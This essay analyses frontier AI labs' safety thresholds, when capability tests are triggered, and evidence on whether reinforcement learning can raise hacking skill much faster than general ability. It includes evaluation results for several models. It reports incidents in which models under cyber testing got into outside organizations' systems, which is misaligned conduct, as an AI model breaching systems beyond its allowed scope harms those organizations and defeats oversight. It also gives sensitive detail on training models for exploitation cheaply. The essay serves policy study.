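Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new weapons that could be at least as destructive as COVID-19. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage if misaligned. The fourth concerns automating research in key fields, though for now Anthropic tests it only on AI research.

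| Domain | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Two levels | Two levels | Two levels |
| Cyber | Two levels | One level | None |
| AI research | Two levels | Two levels | One level |
| Manipulation | None | One level, exploratory | None |
| Escaping human control | Under study | One lower level | One level |

Setting a limit for each domain requires a list of domains, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't agree on one. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, while Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for manipulation. OpenAI also tracks a domain only if it can measure the dangerous ability, which leaves out dangers that nobody knows how to test for.

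The most notable gap in Anthropic's list is cyber. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in cyber abilities over earlier models, and largely for that reason the company gave the model only to selected partners. According to a footnote, this decision did not come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had no cyber threshold. Anthropic chose to be careful, but a company in more of a hurry could have put the model on general sale under the same policy.

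### What prompts a new assessment

A danger threshold is only useful if somebody checks whether a model has crossed it, so each policy also needs a trigger, a rule for when to run the full tests again. Triggers are the closest thing to step limits in these documents, and some triggers again use general measures.

Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to the public. For a later version, it decides whether the model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and whether the change could undermine the reasons for judging the risks acceptable. After a post-training run, it compares the new version with the last fully assessed version on factors such as size, origin and performance on general capability benchmarks. It "may" also run lighter versions of its tests for each domain.

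Because of that "may", the outcome depends on which tests staff choose. If they run the light cyber tests every time, they should notice a leap in hacking ability. But general benchmarks average over many skills, so if staff rely on those, a version with a lot of extra training in hacking could look too similar to its predecessor to need a full assessment. Nothing would then prompt Google DeepMind to check the new version against its cyber threshold.

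OpenAI ties its trigger more closely to the dangers. Its framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks its existing safeguards do not address. That includes every frontier model it plans to release, as well as minor updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". But under a footnote, models that OpenAI fine-tunes (trains further, often on narrow material) from one that was below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. Proponents of domain limits worry about this kind of narrow training, and under the exception a jump that nobody suspects would ordinarily lead to no additional measures.

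Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes an analysis of a newly released model if the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed. Anthropic doesn't put a number on "significantly" or tie the phrase to any one domain. The trigger is more specific for models that only its own staff use. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that such a model could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did.

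Anthropic used to have a numerical trigger for new tests. The first version of its policy, from 2023, called for them after every fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. It also called for tests every three months, to pick up gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The tests were meant to leave a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed would need at least six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A fourfold rise would not use up that buffer, as long as dangerous abilities grow with effective compute and not with a small amount of targeted training.

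The scheme was hard to carry out. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not predict the buffer with confidence using its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The second version of the policy kept the fourfold figure but applied it to automated tests in risk-relevant domains. This was the closest precedent for a step rule by domain, though its purpose was to decide when to test. The third version of the policy replaced it in February 2026.

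Anthropic's current policy has one rule about the speed of AI progress. Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if aggregate capabilities improve at twice their earlier pace and automation is a plausible reason. The rule measures general progress rather than progress in any one hazardous domain.

Few people, if any, have argued in print for exactly the rule above, which limits the size of the step in each hazardous domain. Pachocki and Kaplan do not ask for it, and none of the three companies' policies contains it. But its parts are familiar, since Pachocki wants limits on general steps and all three companies judge danger by domain.

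### One model at three levels

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much one model's ratings can vary by domain. Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical in cyber. It was High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

These ratings led to different safeguards. Because of the cyber rating, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, restricted access to them, and monitored all use of the model with tools, including by its own staff. In biology, it kept the safeguards for a High model. OpenAI couldn't have determined which of these it needed from a general capability score, however accurate.

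The ratings are not evidence that Astra's cyber skill grew faster than its other skills. The cyber levels describe what a model could do to well-protected systems, while the self-improvement levels describe how much it helps OpenAI's researchers. Nobody designed "High" to mean the same amount of ability in both. A model whose skills had all improved at the same rate could get three different ratings, because some thresholds are easier to reach than others. The biology rating is also partly a precaution. Astra passed the warning level on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI thinks two of those tests may be saturated.

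A rating also can't show how large a step was. A model that goes from High to Critical might have improved by 1 point, just enough to cross the threshold, or by 20 points.

### Whether danger thresholds make step limits unnecessary

A supporter of danger thresholds could argue that the size of a step doesn't matter and that limiting it only adds delay. On this view, a model that gains 21 points in cyber but stays below the threshold is not dangerous enough to need special treatment, and if it ends up above the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards anyway.

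A threshold does not limit how far a model can overshoot it before anyone tests the model. If the threshold for cyber is 160 and the last tested model scored 155, a jump of 21 points puts the next one at 176, which is 16 points past the threshold. The developer has never tested a model above 155, and the safeguards it planned for a model at 160 may not be enough. With a step limit of 3 points, the next model could score at most 158 and the one after that at most 161, so the developer could test a model just below the threshold and then one just above it.

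In general,

distance past the threshold = size of the step − distance below the threshold before it

so developers can keep the overshoot small in two ways. They can limit the step, or they can start preparing while models are still a long way below the threshold.

Google DeepMind does the second. It sets alert thresholds, which are meant to warn it that a model may reach a danger threshold before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company works out how close the danger is and draws up a response. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used a similar idea. It allowed the company to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

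A margin like this works only if it is at least as wide as the next step. An alert 10 points below the danger threshold gives enough warning of a 5-point step but not of a 21-point one. So a developer that relies on margins already assumes that steps in each domain will be no larger than the margin. A step limit turns that assumption into a rule. Google DeepMind plans to test more often or move its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that the margin has become too small. That is sensible, but it uses past steps to predict the next one, and the danger comes from a step much larger than the earlier ones.

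Very wide margins could do the job of a step limit, but they would require safeguards earlier than necessary. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. A company that applied such measures 25 points early would spend extra computing power on models that posed little danger. A step limit could be less of a burden if large leaps are rare, because it would seldom delay anyone.

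Astra shows both the value and the weakness of thresholds. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the policy before any of its models reached Critical. If a model did reach Critical, OpenAI was supposed to halt its further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. The results had come in over the previous few days, and the company had reached this conclusion the night before.

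OpenAI paused the work with Astra that was already under way without the stricter controls, and continued to develop the model under new controls. This satisfied the rule about halting only if the new controls counted as the missing Critical standard. On August 18 the company was still preparing the new version of its framework, and it released Astra on September 3.

The threshold worked in that OpenAI noticed the problem and strengthened its safeguards before the public got Astra. But the company requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and it didn't learn that Astra might be Critical until the model already existed. It also hadn't updated the policy first, as planned.

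A step limit would not necessarily have done better. If OpenAI had tested only the finished model, it would have learned of the excessive step and the crossing at the same time. To stop a step partway, a developer has to test during training, often enough that a skill is unlikely to rise by more than its limit between tests. The most useful effect of a domain limit may be to tie the frequency of testing to how fast the dangerous skill is growing, instead of to the calendar or the release schedule.

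Testing can itself be dangerous, which is another reason to care about overshoot. OpenAI's August 18 post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, attributes the company's new precautions to the possible Critical rating and to an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In August, eWeek reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had gotten into outside systems during an internal cyber test, and that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached real organizations during evaluations. OpenAI says Astra was not the model that exploited Hugging Face.

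If a model can do harm during the test that measures its abilities, protections must be in place before the test begins. Those protections were designed with earlier models in mind, so they are more likely to hold if the new model is only a little better at breaking through them. That depends on how much its hacking ability has improved, regardless of the change in its general score.

Supporters of thresholds are right that step limits waste effort when models are far from dangerous. A 21-point gain that takes a model from hopeless to poor at designing viruses hurts nobody, and stopping to investigate it would take time that testers could spend on something else. It makes more sense to apply a domain's step limit only once models are close enough to the threshold that one large step could cross it.

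The limit should then also apply above the threshold. OpenAI has no cyber level higher than Critical, so every later model at least as good at hacking as Astra should get the same rating, whether it is 1 point better or 30.

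## Does post-training raise one skill without the rest?

The case for domain limits depends on the claim that post-training can raise one skill and leave the others roughly unchanged. Since 2025, several groups have checked this by training a model on one subject and testing it on others.

### How reinforcement learning strengthens a skill

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks repeats a short cycle many times. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a large version of it:

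1. The training program picks a task, and the model attempts it 16 times. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. A grading program scores each attempt, for example by running the model's code against a set of tests. In the simplest case a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0.
3. The training program subtracts the average score of the 16 attempts from each score.
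4. It adjusts the model's weights to make the above-average attempts more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it, so the adjustment pushes the model strongly toward what worked. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, and Xiaomi discards such tasks.

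The choice of tasks matters a great deal because training can only strengthen behavior that the model shows, at least occasionally, while attempting them. Some of that behavior is useful in every domain, such as checking an answer before giving it, but some is useful in only one, such as knowing how a particular kind of program tends to crash. Xiaomi's task mix was 68% coding, 13% visual design, 12% general tool use, 4% cyber and 3% following long contexts.

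### Why hacking suits the method better than laboratory biology

Xiaomi used known software flaws for its cyber training. The model receives a program's source code, a working copy and a description of one flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. OSS-Fuzz, a public bug-finding project, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed examples. When the program crashes, a diagnostic tool reports the type of flaw and where in the code it occurred. The grader only compares these with the known answer, which takes almost no computing power.

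Other kinds of hacking are also easy to grade. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes training a small model to turn an ordinary Linux account into one with full control of the machine, and gives automatic checking as the reason for choosing that skill. In capture-the-flag contests, the hacker has to find a hidden string, so a program can recognize success. But *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that finding the string does not show how the model got it, so training may reward a shortcut.

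Laboratory biology has no such grader. A program can mark a multiple-choice question about viruses, but someone has to carry out a procedure to find out whether it works, and cells can take days to grow. Xiaomi's training run needed about 25,000 graded attempts for each adjustment of the weights. The company's report lists scientific research among the fields where it is difficult to check work reliably during training.

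Even written science questions are hard to use in reinforcement learning. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used a small AI model to judge science answers because a correct answer can be written in many ways. They found that the science data and the judge were noisier than in other fields. Their filters reduced 232,000 questions to 3,600.

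Developers can also teach such skills by training a model to imitate demonstrations or to score well with a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Xiaomi trained specialist models on demonstrations for tasks that are hard to check, then trained its main model to match the specialists. So a company can target biology too, but it gets slower or less reliable feedback than it would for hacking.

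### Training on one subject and testing on the others

Cheng and colleagues took 3,000 tasks from each of six fields: math, code, science, logic puzzles, reading tables, and simulation (predicting what code will do without running it). They trained one copy of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on each field and another copy on all six. They did this at two model sizes and got similar patterns.

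The model improved readily at math, code and science when trained in other fields, but improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this is because the model saw a great deal of math, code and science in pretraining, and practice at almost any kind of reasoning helps bring that knowledge out.

Zebra puzzles (logic puzzles about who lives in which house) are the clearest example of a separate skill. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the full collection, which included such puzzles, scored 39% on these puzzles. Three models that other groups had trained from the same starting point, mainly on math or science, scored 1% or less.

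Transfer was also weaker on hard tests, even within math and code. Training in another field helped with basic programming exercises but much less with competition problems. This is a problem for general measures because the skills people worry about, such as attacking a well-defended network, are presumably hard too.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared two ways of training on the same math problems. One copy of Qwen3-14B learned by reinforcement, with a reward for correct answers. Another learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. These are some of the scores, in percent:

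| Test | Before training | Reinforcement on math | Imitation on math |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 43 points in competition math, 15 in science and 11 in programming. Imitation raised the math score by almost as much, 39 points, but made the model worse at programming and at following instructions. A plain average of the four tests would have risen by only 4 points after imitation, hiding the kind of jump in one domain that supporters of domain limits have in mind.

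Later work also points to a difference between reinforcement learning and imitation. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes training a small model to find mathematical counterexamples. The model's score on grade-school word problems rose from 83% to 88% after reinforcement learning but was 82% after imitation alone.

Another follow-up, *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), partly corrects Cheng's result. Yang and colleagues trained small models on largely the same collection. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points and training on math raised them by 5.0, so simulation can improve without direct training if the developer trains on the right related field. Math was among the fields that helped the others least. When Yang and colleagues compared how training on each field changed the weights, they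 found that math and code often moved them in directions that did little for the other fields or even worked against them.

The best evidence for broad transfer comes from Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 math problems that contained almost no programming, and its score on HumanEval, a set of basic programming exercises, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. A second copy, trained only on everyday chat requests with a reward model as the grader, rose from 71.6% to 79.2% on a standard math test, close to the 79.8% reached by the copy trained on math. The math-trained copy still did better on the hardest competition problems (14.3% against 11.7%).

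This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning teaches one subject at a time. But the experiment, like those of Cheng and Huan, started with a model that had only been pretrained. Yin and colleagues also found that 1,000 requests were enough for most of the gains in math and code. Training therefore seems to have brought out abilities the model already had, which a developer can do only once. A capability step starts from a model that has already been through heavy post-training, so the next round may improve a narrower range of skills than these results suggest.

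### Narrower gains in agents

Two studies of agents (models that act in an environment over many steps) began with models that had already had some post-training. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in one environment at a time and tested it in all five. The gains are in percentage points:

| Training environment | Gain there | Average gain in the other four |
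|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| Online shopping | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| Crafting game | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| Grid world | 21.8 | −3.2 |
| Questions with a search engine | 14.9 | 5.9 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 points in the others. But training in one environment sometimes had a large effect on another. Training on search questions raised the shopping score from 29% to 47%, while training in the grid world instead cut it to 10%.

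*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found that training a model on one kind of task made it worse at others. The researchers gave a model from Meta's open-weight Llama family some practice in several environments, then trained it on household tasks with reinforcement learning. Its success rate on household tasks rose by 61 percentage points, but its success rate fell from 38% to 31% in shopping, from 14% to 10% in a box-pushing puzzle, and from 18% to 10% in a simulated science laboratory, even though the laboratory and household tasks involve handling objects in much the same way. The average across the four environments rose by about 10 points.

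These are small models in simple simulated worlds, each with its own commands and rules, so each model partly learns how to operate its particular world. A large company's model can already use a computer, so more of what it learns on one task should carry over to the next.

Companies also train on far more variety. In *LatentGym* (2026), a model trained in three game-like environments did 14% better on average in a fourth it had never seen. *CrossEnv* (2026) reports that models trained on tasks combining several environments also improved on new combinations and on longer tasks. Liu and colleagues improved transfer just by adding irrelevant details to the model's input, which forced it to pick out the relevant ones.

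So how narrow the gains are depends partly on which training tasks a company chooses. A company that wants a good general model will mix its tasks and get broad gains. But a step limit also has to work for a company that trains on a narrow set of tasks, or that adds a large batch of hacking exercises to an otherwise ordinary mix.

### Claude's strengths in software and math

Released models show the effects of such choices. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude were better at software engineering and worse at math than their general scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index would predict. The software advantage remains in recent models, but the math gap may be closing. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within 1 point of their general level in math.

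Like Epoch's earlier finding of Claudiness, this fits the idea that a developer's priorities shape its models. But it is weak evidence about post-training, because Anthropic could have produced the same pattern by pretraining on more code. The narrowing gap is ambiguous too. Anthropic may have trained harder on math, or its models' math skills may have caught up as the models improved in general.

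Domain scores cannot show whether models across the industry have improved more in one domain than in others. Epoch's comparison can therefore reveal one company's specialty but would miss one that the whole industry shared.

### What happens when developers train for hacking

A small amount of training can noticeably improve hacking skill. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes training Qwen3 models to imitate successful runs at capture-the-flag challenges. According to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, training on 486 such runs raised scores by up to 11.6 percentage points. All the benchmarks were hacking contests, so the results don't show whether the models got better or worse at anything else.

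Even within cyber, the Linux experiment doesn't show how well the model would do at other attacks, because 10 of its 12 test scenarios used families of flaws that also appeared in training.

Xiaomi tested its model much more widely. This table compares MiMo-V2.6-Pro with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using Xiaomi's scores in percent:

| Test | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
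|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 19.0 | 71.9 | 73.0 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 16.0 | 53.1 | 45.8 |
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 40.0 | 94.0 | not given |
| ExploitGym (building attacks) | 0.2 | 17.8 | 30.3 |
| ExploitBench (stages of an attack) | 16.6 | 47.9 | 78.5 |

Scores rose about as much on long programming tasks (53 points) as on the hacking benchmark CyberGym (54 points). Xiaomi changed several things between the two models, including the data it used just before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the table how much the cyber exercises contributed.

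Xiaomi's model shows that hacking is more than one skill. Xiaomi trained it to trigger known flaws, and it became very good at that. But it was well behind GPT-5.6 Sol at the further step of building a working attack, although the two were about equal at programming. So programming ability doesn't determine how well a model can build attacks. A developer with a good stock of exercises in building attacks might close that gap without much change in its model's programming scores.

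Cost would not prevent this. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the Pro model. If cyber tasks cost the same as the others, their 4% share came to about $100,000. Tasks vary widely in length, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower, but it would still be small for a leading company.

OpenAI also has a specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports outside tests suggesting that GPT-5.5-Cyber is as good as Claude Mythos Preview at finding bugs and writing attacks. Measuring how much the specialization added would require comparing it with ordinary GPT-5.5 under the same conditions. Even then, the specialized version might score higher partly because it refuses fewer requests, which would not be a gain in skill.

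### Where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

The best-known jump in hacking ability does not seem to have come from training of this kind. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these skills. They call the skills "a downstream consequence" of the model getting better at coding, reasoning and working on its own, and say the same improvements made it better at fixing flaws.

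That account is plausible. Anthropic also reported large gains over Claude Opus 4.6, its previous leading model, on many benchmarks outside cyber. And most of the work of finding a security flaw is also part of debugging: reading code closely, guessing what might go wrong and running the program to check.

Only Anthropic knows what was in the training mix, however, and "explicitly" doesn't rule out incidental training. A large collection of coding tasks could include repairs to security flaws without anyone intending to teach hacking. Still, Carlini and colleagues were in a position to know the company's aims, and nothing in the public record contradicts them. So the claim that narrow training causes the dangerous jumps fails for its most prominent example.

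This weakens the case for domain limits less than it might seem, because a hazardous skill can grow much faster than the average even when a developer improves everything at once. Suppose an attack takes 20 consecutive steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about 1% of attempts (0.8 to the 20th power). If general training makes the model moderately more reliable at everything, raising its success rate on each step to 95%, the attack succeeds in about 36% of attempts.

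The example is made up, but Anthropic saw a similar pattern. Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to build working attacks from flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. Building an attack takes a long chain of dependent steps, so we would expect to see this effect there.

A general measure is more likely to catch this kind of jump than one caused by narrow training, because the general score rises too. But the rise in the general score would still be a poor guide to the size of the jump. The limit would have to be low enough to stop a moderate general gain because some skill that depends on many steps going right might be about to start working.

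### Which skills a developer could raise alone

Post-training gains in reasoning on written problems are fairly broad. It is hard to use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at math without also improving its science and programming, except on the hardest problems. By contrast, when a model is trained on unfamiliar puzzles or in self-contained environments, most of the gain can be limited to the training environment, and other scores can even fall.

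Hacking probably falls between the two. It draws heavily on programming, so it will usually improve with general ability, as Anthropic says it did in Mythos Preview. But targeted exercises can improve parts of it, and developers can get those exercises in large numbers and grade them automatically. None of the experiments above trained a capable model on hacking alone and then tested its other skills, so we can't use the twelve-to-one ratio from simple environments to estimate how far hacking could pull ahead. Still, it seems possible to raise hacking skill a lot, at little cost, without raising other skills nearly as much.

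Reinforcement learning is less likely to cause such a rise in biology, because scores on written biology questions should mostly rise along with those in the rest of science, and bench work is too slow to grade at scale. A developer that wanted a sharp gain in practical biology would have to rely more on expert demonstrations. In Huan's experiment, training by imitation did the most damage to other skills, so a model could become much better at the skill it copied while its average score stayed almost flat.

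## Did cyber ability outrun general ability in 2026?

Cyber is a good domain to check for a hidden jump because developers can train models on parts of it cheaply, attacks depend on long chains of steps, and outside groups have tested it more openly than other hazardous domains.

To show that cyber ability outran general ability, we need a model whose hacking improved a lot while its general score rose by an ordinary amount. If the general score had risen as much as hacking did, the step would have exceeded a limit on that score anyway. Two candidates are Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

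### Mythos Preview's lead in cyber

For its June study of Mythos Preview, Epoch AI gathered all the public evidence it could find on the cyber skills of leading models. It combined about fifteen test suites into the Cyber ECI, or 34 benchmarks if each difficulty tier and simulated network is counted separately. The tests range from hacking contests to attacks on whole simulated networks. Most measure how well a model can build a working attack, and only one is explicitly about defense.

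Mythos Preview's lead of about 7 months over the trend compares with about 3 for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days later. The 90% intervals, 3 to 13 months and 1 to 5, overlap, but Epoch still concludes that Mythos Preview was much better at building attacks. (Some observers had called the two models equal, partly because they were looking at scores from an early version of Mythos Preview or at tests that both models nearly aced.)

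Much of the improvement came from four suites. One of them, SCONE-Bench, uses 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Anthropic, which built the test, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded against every contract it tried.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* shows uneven gains even within cyber. The model continued the existing trend of improvement on hacking contests, where each challenge stands alone, and improved significantly on simulated multi-step attacks. AISI calls the model a step up in a field that was already moving fast.

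One of those simulations, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives results from May, when a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

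AISI concluded from GPT-5.5's results that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The jump is therefore less likely to have come from something peculiar to Anthropic's training. Anthropic and OpenAI could both have trained their models for hacking that spring, but it is at least as likely that both improved their models' general ability and hacking ability rose as a result.

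### Building attacks and finding flaws

An attacker has to find a flaw in some software and then work out how to exploit it, which means using it to do something the software's owner doesn't want. Anthropic's system card describes Mythos Preview as a step change in both skills. Epoch agrees about exploitation but is unsure about finding flaws.

One reason is that no good public test of finding flaws in source code is still hard for leading models. The closest thing is a private Anthropic benchmark in which the model has to find a flaw and at least make the program crash. Mythos Preview succeeded 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May, and 80% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 on this test is clear, but much smaller than its lead over Opus 4.6 in building attacks from Firefox flaws.

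Epoch therefore counted the serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organizations that had used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving the model to defenders. The count was 142% higher than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% higher in May. Epoch expects the figures to grow because public records lag behind discoveries.

That looks like proof of a leap, but the count depends on effort as well as skill:

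flaws found = money spent on searching × flaws found per dollar

If organizations spend three times as much on searching, the number of vulnerabilities found can triple even if the models don't improve. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort called Daybreak. Measuring the model's contribution would require searching the same code with an older and a newer model on the same budget. Epoch found no such comparison.

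Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognizing a flaw is presumably easier than finding it in a large program, so this result is weaker than it sounds. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, had reportedly already run several AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. But curl may have had few flaws left to find, in which case the test could not have shown a big improvement.

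The companies in Project Glasswing were more enthusiastic. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as equal to elite security researchers, though it added that the model had found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Epoch warns that these companies received free credits and are not neutral. Palo Alto also compared the models with people, so its estimate doesn't show how much better Mythos Preview was than the model before it.

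Epoch is more confident that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms and is better at telling which flaws matter. Both probably come from its skill at exploiting flaws, since turning a suspected flaw into a working attack confirms that the flaw is real. People then spend much less time checking its reports.

The jump in cyber ability was clear for exploitation but unproven for finding flaws. The Cyber ECI is based mostly on exploitation tests, so the 7-month lead does not establish a lead in hacking as a whole.

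### The same model's general score

Anthropic's AECI draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its eight best models over time, ending with Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. In months, the lead is

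5.8 / 13.6 × 12 = 5.1

This makes Mythos Preview about 5 months ahead of trend in general ability, compared with 7 in cyber.

The step from the previous model was larger than the lead over the trend, because the trend line rose by about 2.3 points in the two months after Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, the step in general ability was about 8 points. Epoch AI notes that, when it launched its index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the software tasks that models could complete. At that rate, an 8-point gain corresponds to tasks about three times as long.

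A rule that allowed a general step of up to 5 points would have flagged Mythos Preview even if nobody had tested its hacking. Anthropic similarly acted on a general signal before it had finished studying the model's cyber skills. Early signs during training that the model would have very strong general capabilities led Anthropic to carry out, for the first time, a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely.

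The proposed explanations for the jump are also general. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that Mythos Preview fits the old trend once you account for the time that had passed and the renewed ability to make models bigger. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, he adds that Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on Anthropic's line, which he takes as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the line because of its size. Anthropic credits particular advances by its human researchers but doesn't describe them. A bigger model or a better training method would probably improve many skills, not just hacking.

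Mythos Preview improved sharply on both the general and cyber measures, so it is weak evidence that a small general step can hide a large cyber one. Mowshowitz also thought that hacking had become frightening while other skills, as far as anyone could tell, had not. This could be true even if all skills improved at the same rate, because hacking may have been the first to reach a dangerous level.

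### Whether the two leads are comparable

The difference between 5 months and 7 is too small to mean much by itself. Mythos Preview's cyber lead could be as short as 3 months, and its general score is uncertain too, because Anthropic had few tests hard enough for it. In the original system card, Anthropic found that its rate of progress after a chosen date was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on the date. Anthropic also warns that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker. If some of the internal benchmarks test hacking, the general score partly reflects the same leap as the Cyber ECI.

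A bigger problem is that the two leads are measured from different trend lines. Anthropic's line includes only its own models, while Epoch's Cyber ECI covers several companies. Anthropic was slightly behind on Epoch AI's public index of general ability in early 2026. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.2 on the same day, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 a month later. A model could therefore be far above Anthropic's line but only slightly above a line that includes other companies' models.

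Epoch's table has no general score for Mythos Preview. Anthropic says AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ones because few models and tests link the two sets of results. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used a Claude model to convert the scores to the public scale and found a less impressive jump. His result is disputable because his figure for Claude 3 Opus does not match Epoch's public one, although most of his other figures do.

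Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 have scores on both scales, which allows a rough conversion. Mythos Preview was about 8 AECI points above Opus 4.6 and about 4.5 above Opus 4.7. Adding those gaps to the older models' public scores of 155.0 and 155.9 puts Mythos Preview at about 163 or 160. A straight line through the record-setting reasoning models in Epoch's table reaches about 159.5 on the day Mythos Preview was announced. By this estimate, Mythos Preview was 1 to 4 points above the industry's general trend, or about 1 to 3 months ahead.

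This estimate assumes that a point means the same on both scales, and Epoch's scores for models at this level are uncertain by about 3 points in each direction. But if the estimate is roughly right, hacking ability was about 4 to 6 months ahead of general ability, not 2, and cyber ability may well have outrun general ability across the industry that spring. The conclusion about step limits doesn't change, because a developer would compare Mythos Preview with its own last tested model, and the general step between those two was large.

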